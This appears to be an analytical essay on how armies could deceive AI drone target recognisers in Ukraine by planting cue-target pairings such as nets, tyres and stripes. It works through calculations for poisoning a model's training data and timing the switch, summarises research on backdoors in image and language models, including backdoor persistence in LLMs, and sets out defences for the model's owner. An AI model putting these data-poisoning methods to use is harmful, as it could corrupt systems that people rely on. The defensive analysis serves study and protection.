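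CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) comes closest to measuring how conditions affect target recognition. According to the report, drones recognised targets at an average of 1 kilometre in combat and at up to 2 kilometres in optimal conditions, compared with 300 metres for earlier systems. Weather, smoke, nets and movement could all explain the difference between the two newer figures, and CSIS did not separate their effects in that comparison. The Avengers Labs menu has entries such as tanks in winter and trucks at night, so its engineers could check accuracy season by season, much as researchers check the worst group in Waterbirds. The published accounts give no results from such a check.

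Sources disagree on whether covers work, and none of those cited here offered a test result. CSIS reported that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye, whereas Moore thought a few tyres could defeat many models. Both may be right if the training images included thousands of camouflage nets and no tyres. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that the stripes would certainly affect a detector whose training images did not include them. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, doubted that stripes would matter much, because a human operator still chooses the target and may not see the paint through a thermal camera.

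The speed of retraining is also a matter of opinion. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, expects any paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life". He estimates that engineers would need thousands of images of striped vehicles to retrain a model, and the Russians could then change the paint, restarting the cycle. Moore described a retraining cycle that might take six months, after which the enemy could put something other than tyres on the wings the next day. Her figure was hypothetical, but it is sometimes the only one available. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian defence innovation agency, told RFE/RL that both sides adapt continuously but declined to give specifics.

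Collecting the pictures is unlikely to be the slow part. If one in a hundred of the 100,000 monthly streams showed a striped truck, analysts would have 1,000 views of striped trucks within a month. Kirichenko and colleagues repaired their bird recogniser with a few hundred images, and retraining the last layer takes minutes. Somebody still has to notice the change, label the pictures, test the new model and load it onto drones that may already be with units at the front.

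### Whether any habit could have served as a planted pairing

The tyres placed on aircraft are the closest example of planted misleading context. They appeared on expensive aircraft at a small number of bases, at least some crews kept them there for more than a year, and one command could have enforced a rule about their use. At Engels-2, real bombers had tyres, while the fakes were only painted on the ground. A recogniser trained on labelled satellite images from those months might have learned that tyres indicate a real aircraft.

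But Russia would have gained little from breaking that link. An observer probably has years of pictures of bare bombers from before 2023, and removing the tyres would make the aircraft look as they do in those pictures. The link could have helped Russia only by drawing fire to a dummy with tyres on it. The War Zone's photographs also do not show what share of the fleet had tyres at any one time.

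By June 2026 the stripes were too new and too varied to have become paired with targets in training data. Retraining could change that. Few trucks other than Russian military ones have zebra stripes, so a model trained on thousands of striped trucks would probably learn to treat stripes as a sign of a target. Russia could then paint stripes on wrecks so that Ukraine wastes drones on them. Leaving the stripes off would not hide a truck, because the older footage is full of plain ones.

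RFE/RL suggests that a Ukrainian model would probably have learned two more cues, forest-green paint and the letter Z that marks Russian vehicles. Like a destroyer's grey hull, both are part of the vehicle, but a model can still use them as shortcuts. The Z has been in use since the invasion began, far longer than the stripes. No reported test of what such a model learns supports the suggestion. If RFE/RL is right, a vehicle in another colour without the letter would be harder to recognise, and Russia could have caused this without planning a deception.

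Shells fitted over tanks make a poor cue for a switch because crews would have to remove them and face drones without that protection. Both armies use them, so a shell does little to distinguish a Russian tank from a Ukrainian one. Putting a shell on a dummy would be cheap, since a sheet of corrugated iron on a frame hides whatever is underneath, as the Sunshields did in Operation Bertram.

No one in these accounts claims to have intended a pairing. In *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, and Peter Singer distinguish deception that increases the enemy's uncertainty from deception that reduces it by making a wrong answer attractive. Tyres and stripes are attempts at the first kind, while a planted pairing is an attempt at the second, which takes far more coordination.

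### Thousands of units or one order

Extending the nets and tarpaulins example shows how much coordination the deception needs. An army orders patterned nets for real vehicles and plain tarpaulins for decoys. Units that follow the order use the correct cover 95% of the time. The rest use whatever cover they have, so half of their real vehicles and half of their decoys are under nets. The table gives the resulting evidence ratio of the cover. It also gives the probability of "real" that an idealised recogniser assigns after the switch to a real vehicle under a tarpaulin, when the vehicle's own appearance favours "real" 10 to 1.

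| Units that follow the order | Evidence ratio of the cover | "Real" after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 91% |
| 20% | 1.4 to 1 | 87% |
| 50% | 2.6 to 1 | 79% |
| 80% | 6.1 to 1 | 62% |
| 90% | 9.5 to 1 | 51% |
| All | 19 to 1 | 34% |

Even if nine units in ten obey, the recogniser still narrowly gets the right answer. The army needs nearly everyone to comply, including units that have run out of nets and crews who would rather have a metal shell. Covers in Ukraine have mostly spread from the bottom up, with a crew or workshop trying something and others copying or changing it. Covers that spread this way may become common, but nothing stops people from putting them on decoys too.

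Ryan and Singer list six principles of deception from US doctrine. One is centralised planning and control, so that different units don't tell the enemy conflicting stories. Units may carry out a deception separately, provided they all follow a single plan. They note that NATO's doctrine has no equivalent mechanism for coordination. A central order is most practical for rare equipment that few people handle, such as bombers and long-range air-defence launchers, and would be hardest to enforce for trucks.

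The doctrine also calls for strict secrecy, which limits how many people know the plan. Crews can follow a rule about nets without knowing its purpose, but they can also take photographs with their phones. Pictures of the tyre-covered Su-34 and the striped trucks reached the public partly through Telegram channels. A soldier's photograph of a real launcher under the wrong cover could reveal an exception that no enemy drone had recorded.

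Another principle is timeliness. Planners have to allow for the time the enemy takes to collect information, analyse it and decide what to do. Against a recogniser, they must also allow for the time it takes to label data, retrain the model and deliver it to the drones, and they would have to estimate these delays without knowing the enemy's schedule.

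## How long the pairing must be kept up: a worked example

There seems to be no published estimate of how long an army would have to keep up a planted pairing before an enemy's recogniser learned it. The example below is invented and its figures are round guesses, but the calculation shows which figures matter.

An observer holds 2,000 older images of an army's rocket launcher, and none of them shows a patterned net. It collects another 400 images a month. The army then starts keeping its launchers under patterned nets, and 95% of the new images (380 a month) show the net. After *m* months, the share of all launcher images that show the net is

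share = 380*m* / (2,000 + 400*m*)

This gives 16% after one month, 52% after six, 67% after 12 and 80% after 27. An equivalent formula is 0.95 × *m* / (*m* + 5), where 5 is the size of the archive in months of collection. The share reaches half its ceiling after five months and then rises more and more slowly. The ceiling is 95% because one new image in twenty shows a launcher without its net.

If the engineers train only on the last 12 months of images, the share reaches 95% once the pairing has lasted a year.

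### Drawing fire to a dummy, or hiding a launcher

Suppose 1% of the observer's images of other objects, such as trucks and tractors, include a patterned net. After 12 months, 67% of the launcher images include one, so a net is 67-to-1 evidence for "launcher". A missing net is only 3-to-1 evidence against "launcher", because the net is missing from 33% of launcher images and 99% of the others. If the engineers use only the last 12 months of images, the net is missing from just 5% of launcher images, and the ratio rises to about 20 to 1.

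The table applies these ratios to the idealised recogniser from the first section, which starts with equal odds for both answers. The dummy's own appearance favours "other object" 10 to 1, and the real launcher's favours "launcher" 10 to 1. The last two columns give the probability of "launcher" when the army puts a net over the dummy or removes the net from the real launcher.

| Training images | Share with net | Net present, for "launcher" | Net missing, against "launcher" | Dummy with net | Launcher without net |
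|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole archive, 1 month of pairing | 16% | 16 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 61% | 89% |
| Whole archive, 6 months | 52% | 52 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 84% | 83% |
| Whole archive, 12 months | 67% | 67 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 87% | 77% |
| Whole archive, 27 months | 80% | 80 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 89% | 67% |
| Last 12 months only | 95% | 95 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 90% | 34% |

The pairing makes a dummy look real in less than three weeks. By then about 10% of the launcher images show the net, which is enough for the net to outweigh the dummy's appearance. The observer also has over 200 images with the net, more than the ten to a hundred that affected networks in the experiments on rare cues.

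The army must keep up the pairing far longer before it can hide a real launcher by taking off its net. The missing net outweighs the launcher's appearance only when more than 90% of the launcher images show a net. If the observer uses its whole archive, reaching that share takes 92 months, or over seven and a half years. It would take just under four years if every new image showed the net, and it would never happen if only 90% did. The army can do it in about a year only if the observer discards its older images.

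As with the unusual cover in the calculation on rare cues, a net is strong evidence for a launcher even if few launchers have one, but its absence is strong evidence against a launcher only if nearly all of them do. The quick exploit therefore depends on nets appearing in only 1% of the other images. If they appeared in a fifth of those images, a net would be only 3.4-to-1 evidence for "launcher" after 12 months, and the dummy would score 25%.

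### Hiding a launcher under the decoys' cover

The army has a faster way to hide its launchers if the observer labels decoys as a separate class. Suppose the army also sets out dummies and keeps 95% of them under plain tarpaulins. The observer has no older images of these dummies, so the cued share for this class is 95% from the first month.

Suppose too that the older images show no launchers under tarpaulins, and that in the new images every launcher without a net is under one. After one month, 20 of the 2,400 launcher images (under 1%) show a tarpaulin, and a tarpaulin favors "decoy" by about 114 to 1. A real launcher under a tarpaulin would then score only 8% for "launcher" against "decoy". After a year of lapses, the ratio falls to 27 to 1 and the score rises to 27%.

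The archive's 2,000 older images help the army here because they show launchers without tarpaulins, which makes a tarpaulin look even less typical of a launcher. Without those images, the ratio would be 19 to 1 and the launcher would score 34%.

This route works only if the analysts label the dummies as decoys and keep enough of the images to train on. Otherwise the army has to use the slow method.

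### Repeated views, simple cues and stray photographs

The sums count every image equally, but ten neighbouring views of one parked launcher are near-duplicates, as Shaya warns, and a model learns much less from them than from ten launchers in ten places. Suppose the 400 new images a month show only 40 distinct scenes, while the 2,000 older images show 1,000. If we count scenes instead of images, the archive equals 25 months of collection instead of five, and the army needs five years to reach the 67% it seemed to reach in one. If the older images came from a few exercises and the new ones from many places, the pairing would become established faster than in the table.

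Networks also rely more on cues that are easy to learn, so a bold net in 50% of the images might mislead them more than a subtle net in 80%.

Whether the model has seen the cue before may also matter. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) argues mathematically that a model tends to rely more on a cue after training if the cue was new to it, which shows up as large errors on the images that contain it. In *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, Gu and Shi (2025) report an experiment that suggests the opposite. They trained networks on eight groups of everyday images, then on four new groups, and put a magenta square in the corner of every image in two of the new groups.

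A network trained only on the second stage scored 62.8% on those two groups with the square and 60.8% with it blacked out, a difference within the variation between runs. A network that had learned the first stage, and kept training on some of its images, scored 60.1% with the square and 67.6% without, so the square apparently interfered with its classification. But both groups had the same square, which therefore could not help distinguish them. Both networks might have relied on a cue that appeared in only one class.

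Soldiers' stray photographs and storm-torn nets add unplanned images of launchers without nets. If the observer trains only on the last 12 months, it has 4,800 launcher images, of which 240 lack the net. Another 300 without it would cut the evidence against a bare launcher from 20 to 1 to about 9 to 1 and raise its score from 34% to 52%. Those 300 images would hardly protect the observer against a dummy under a net, because the net would still be 89-to-1 evidence for "launcher".

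### Why the pairing must last until the final retraining

The army wants to deceive the recogniser in service on the day of the switch, so it must keep up the pairing until the cut-off date for that recogniser's training images. Suppose the army stops using nets three months before the cut-off, and the engineers train on the last 12 months of images. Only 71% of the launcher images then show the net, and a missing net is 3.4-to-1 evidence against "launcher" instead of 20 to 1. A bare launcher scores 74%, so a year of discipline would have been largely wasted, although a dummy under a net would still score 88%.

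The army won't know the cut-off date, so in practice it has to keep up the pairing until it makes the switch. This conflicts with Pikner's advice, in the article that Diálogo Américas republished, that deception must keep adapting to an adversary that learns. If an army changes its covers every few months to stay unpredictable, each cover will appear in only a few months of the enemy's training data.

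After the switch, every correctly labelled picture of a bare launcher helps correct the model. At 400 images a month, the observer would have the 300 it needs to reach 52% in about three weeks, and in a war it would probably collect them faster. The small balanced set that repaired the Waterbirds network was about the same size.

To correct the other exploit, the observer needs images of dummies under nets, labelled as something other than launchers. If it has 10,000 images of other objects, 100 of them with nets, it needs about 600 images of netted dummies before the net counts for less than the dummy's appearance. An attack drone that flies up to a dummy could film many such images, but they would show only a few distinct dummies.

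Labelling, testing and delivering the new model may take longer than collecting the pictures, as in Ukraine. The correction will also arrive late if analysts label only the vehicles that the recogniser reports, because they will seldom see the bare launchers it misses. The army would do better to switch all its launchers at once than a few at a time, because the first bare launchers would give the observer corrective images while the rest were still under their nets.

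### Whether a learned cue survives further training

So far the observer has trained a new model from scratch each time. Engineers often save time by training their existing model further on newer images, which is called continual learning or, for a shorter adjustment, fine-tuning. The cue can then persist in the model as well as in the archive.

Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the Truth?*, compared the two approaches on the same images. Each image showed four computer-generated objects, and the correct answer was "yes" if they included a sphere and a small cube. Training had three stages, each with a different misleading cue. In the first stage, a blue object appeared in every "yes" image and in none of the "no" images. The cue was a metal object in the second stage and a large object in the third. The researchers then tested the network on images in which these cues no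 longer gave away the answer. Guessing would score 50% on this test.

They made two versions of the images. In the first, a stage's cue could also appear in the other stages, with either answer. In the second, each cue appeared only in its own stage. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary image network, in per cent.

| Training method | Cues also appear in other stages | Each cue appears only in its own stage |
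|---|---|---|
| All three stages together | 95.7 | 50.0 |
| One stage after another, keeping all earlier images | 72.6 | 49.9 |
| One stage after another, with a store of 100 earlier images | 51.0 | 50.1 |
| One stage after another, newest images only | 50.0 | 48.1 |

Training on all the images together worked only when images from other stages contradicted each cue. Keeping every image was not enough if the network was trained on them in sequence, probably because it began each new stage with a shortcut that already worked. An observer that keeps its whole archive but only continues training its old model may therefore be worse off than calculated. The images were artificial and the cues had no exceptions within a stage, so the real loss might be smaller.

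The last column suggests a tactic. If the army stops using a net altogether when it changes to another cover, the observer will have no later pictures of trucks or tractors under that net to contradict the old link. The army could then use the net again to cover dummies.

In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2023) studied how long networks keep relying on a misleading cue after the training images stop supporting it. They split a set of everyday images into ten training stages. In the first stage, some classes appeared mostly in colour and others mostly in grey, while the other nine stages had no such link. After all ten stages, networks that had started with the misleading one still changed their answers more often than networks that had not when the researchers changed only an image's colour. The effect was strongest in networks trained with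 methods designed to preserve earlier learning.

In photographs of faces, however, ordinary fine-tuning on a second dataset without the link could erase the bias learned from the first. Lee and colleagues also found that bias built up when several training stages shared the same cue, which would favour an army that keeps the same cover through many rounds of retraining.

Research on backdoors is similarly divided. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) planted three ordinary kinds of backdoor in an image network during the first of five training stages. All three stopped working after two or three more stages. The researchers then built backdoors that lasted, but these required tampering with the training software or controlling one training stage, which an army can't do just by appearing in front of a camera. By contrast, Yang and colleagues'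 rare cues barely faded when training continued without the marked images.

Results for language models are also mixed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports an experiment in which poisoned models were trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned text had been mixed into the earlier training. The paper covers only three mixtures and draws no conclusion about the cause.

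*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) shows that retraining on archived clean data can restore a weakened backdoor. The researchers planted a backdoor in a model that judged the sentiment of texts, then trained it on programming and mathematics. When this training included none of the original texts, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, and the model became worse at its original task. When the researchers mixed clean original texts back in, the success rate returned to 100%.

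Clean texts don't contain the trigger, so they can't contradict what a model learns about it. Likewise, the archive's pictures of bare launchers don't show that other things can have a net.

Engineers can also carry a cue into a new model, for example when they train a small model for a drone to copy a large model's answers. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) tested this on image classifiers. The copy learned a planted rule when the clean images used for copying still showed the relation behind the rule, but was not guaranteed to learn it from other images. The observer's most recent launcher pictures would be a poor choice for copying, because 95% of them show the net.

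Fine-tuning on skewed images can damage a network in two ways. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that earlier layers mostly picked up the misleading cue, while later layers mostly forgot the real features. How often the skew occurred affected the forgetting. An observer whose model has forgotten what a bare launcher looks like would have to retrain it to recognize one, even after removing the model's reliance on the net.

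### What the model's owner should keep

The owner of the recogniser should keep its older images and go on training with them. Some research assumes this is impossible. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026), for example, presents a defence for a model that can use only its current dataset because all earlier ones are unavailable. In the launcher example, such a model would train on images with a 95% cued share in the first month.

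A bigger archive gives more protection, but the protection weakens over time. With 10,000 older images instead of 2,000, the cued share would be 31% after a year and still rising. The owner can cap it at 47.5% by always giving the older images half the weight in training, however many new ones arrive. A missing net is then at most 1.9-to-1 evidence against "launcher".

This rule does little against dummies under nets. To counter those, the owner needs pictures of other objects with the net, which it can make by covering its own trucks and photographing them from the air. If it has 10,000 images of other objects, 100 of them with nets, adding 1,000 more with nets would raise the share with nets from 1% to 10%. The table gives the idealised recogniser's probability of "launcher" after a year of pairing.

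| Training images | Dummy with net | Launcher without net |
|---|---|---|
| Last 12 months only | 90% | 34% |
| Whole archive | 87% | 77% |
| Older images given half the weight | 83% | 84% |
| Whole archive, plus 1,000 other objects under nets | 40% | 79% |
| Half the weight to older images, plus 1,000 other objects under nets | 32% | 85% |

Neither measure protects against a launcher hidden under the decoys' tarpaulin. For that, the owner would need around 500 pictures of real launchers under tarpaulins, and the launchers belong to the army trying to deceive the owner.

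Old images can lower accuracy when the size of the training set is fixed. Shaya trained each network on 230 images of every vehicle and tested it on radar images taken at 45°. A network trained entirely on 30° images scored 71.0%, while one trained on half 30° and half 15° images scored 63.9%, because the 15° views were less like the test images. Old pictures showing a launcher in another season, or an earlier version of it, could similarly take the place of more useful ones. Adding them to the recent images is better than replacing recent images with them.

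If the owner can store only a few images, it should balance them. Lee and colleagues kept 2,000 images, with the number for each combination of class and cue as equal as possible, and refitted only the network's last layer on them after the final stage. With one method of continual learning, the share of correct answers that changed with an image's colour fell from 28.0% to 16.8%, while average accuracy rose from 59.6% to 66.9%. As with the Waterbirds repair, the owner must already suspect the cue.

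The owner should also keep its old models. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) subtracted a language model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights to isolate the changes from fine-tuning. They then broke these changes into components and discarded the smaller ones. In tests on several language models, this narrowed the gap between ordinary and misleading examples by up to five times on one dataset, with less than 2 points of accuracy lost.

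Sun and Troitskii call this preliminary evidence, and nobody seems to have tried it on a vehicle recogniser. It is also limited, because when the fine-tuning had only a shortcut to learn, removing the shortcut left little more than the original model.

### What the owner should watch

The simplest sign of a planted pairing is a sudden change in the newest images. In the example, launchers under nets go from none of 2,000 to 380 of 400 in a single month. Their share of the whole archive is still only 16%, which might not look alarming, so the owner should compare each month's images with the earlier ones instead of checking the running total. *ShortcutProbe*'s argument about unfamiliar cues is another reason to look closely at anything new.

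An army that expects this check could introduce the nets gradually. If it raised the share by 5 percentage points a month, it would reach 95% in the nineteenth month, and a 12-month archive would be fully skewed 11 months later. This would take two and a half years instead of one. After the first year, only 23% of the whole archive would show the net, compared with 67% for the sudden change.

Most sudden changes will be innocent, since armies change their nets for ordinary reasons. The owner only has to find out whether the model has started to use the cue, and doesn't have to work out whether the cue was planted, because an accidental one can also mislead the model.

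*UNMASK* (2026) describes a test for this, designed for software that classifies text. In examples where a cue is present but the correct label contradicts it, the test measures how often the model gives the label that usually goes with the cue, then compares this with the rate when the cue is absent. The observer could run it on its 100 images of other objects under nets. If the recogniser called 12 of them launchers, but only 1% of the objects without nets, it would almost certainly be using the net. The test needs conflicting images, and if the army has chosen a cover that appears on nothing else, there won't be any until the observer makes them.

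The owner can also check for misleading cues without suspecting any particular one, by setting aside a few hundred of its oldest launcher images, never training on them, and testing every new model on them. The recogniser trained on the last 12 months of images would recognise its usual launchers almost perfectly, but it would assign a bare launcher from the old set only a 34% probability of being a launcher.

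The gap can be as wide as it was in the radar tests on new scenes. *SpurBreast* (2025) trained networks on breast scans in which the scanner's magnetic field strength matched the diagnosis. Accuracy was about 100% on held-out scans with the same link and about 50% on scans without it.

Launchers change over the years, so some drop in accuracy on the old images is normal. An owner who also runs last year's model on those images can tell whether this year's model does unusually badly. The check would not show that the model also mistakes anything under a net for a launcher, because the old images contain no nets.
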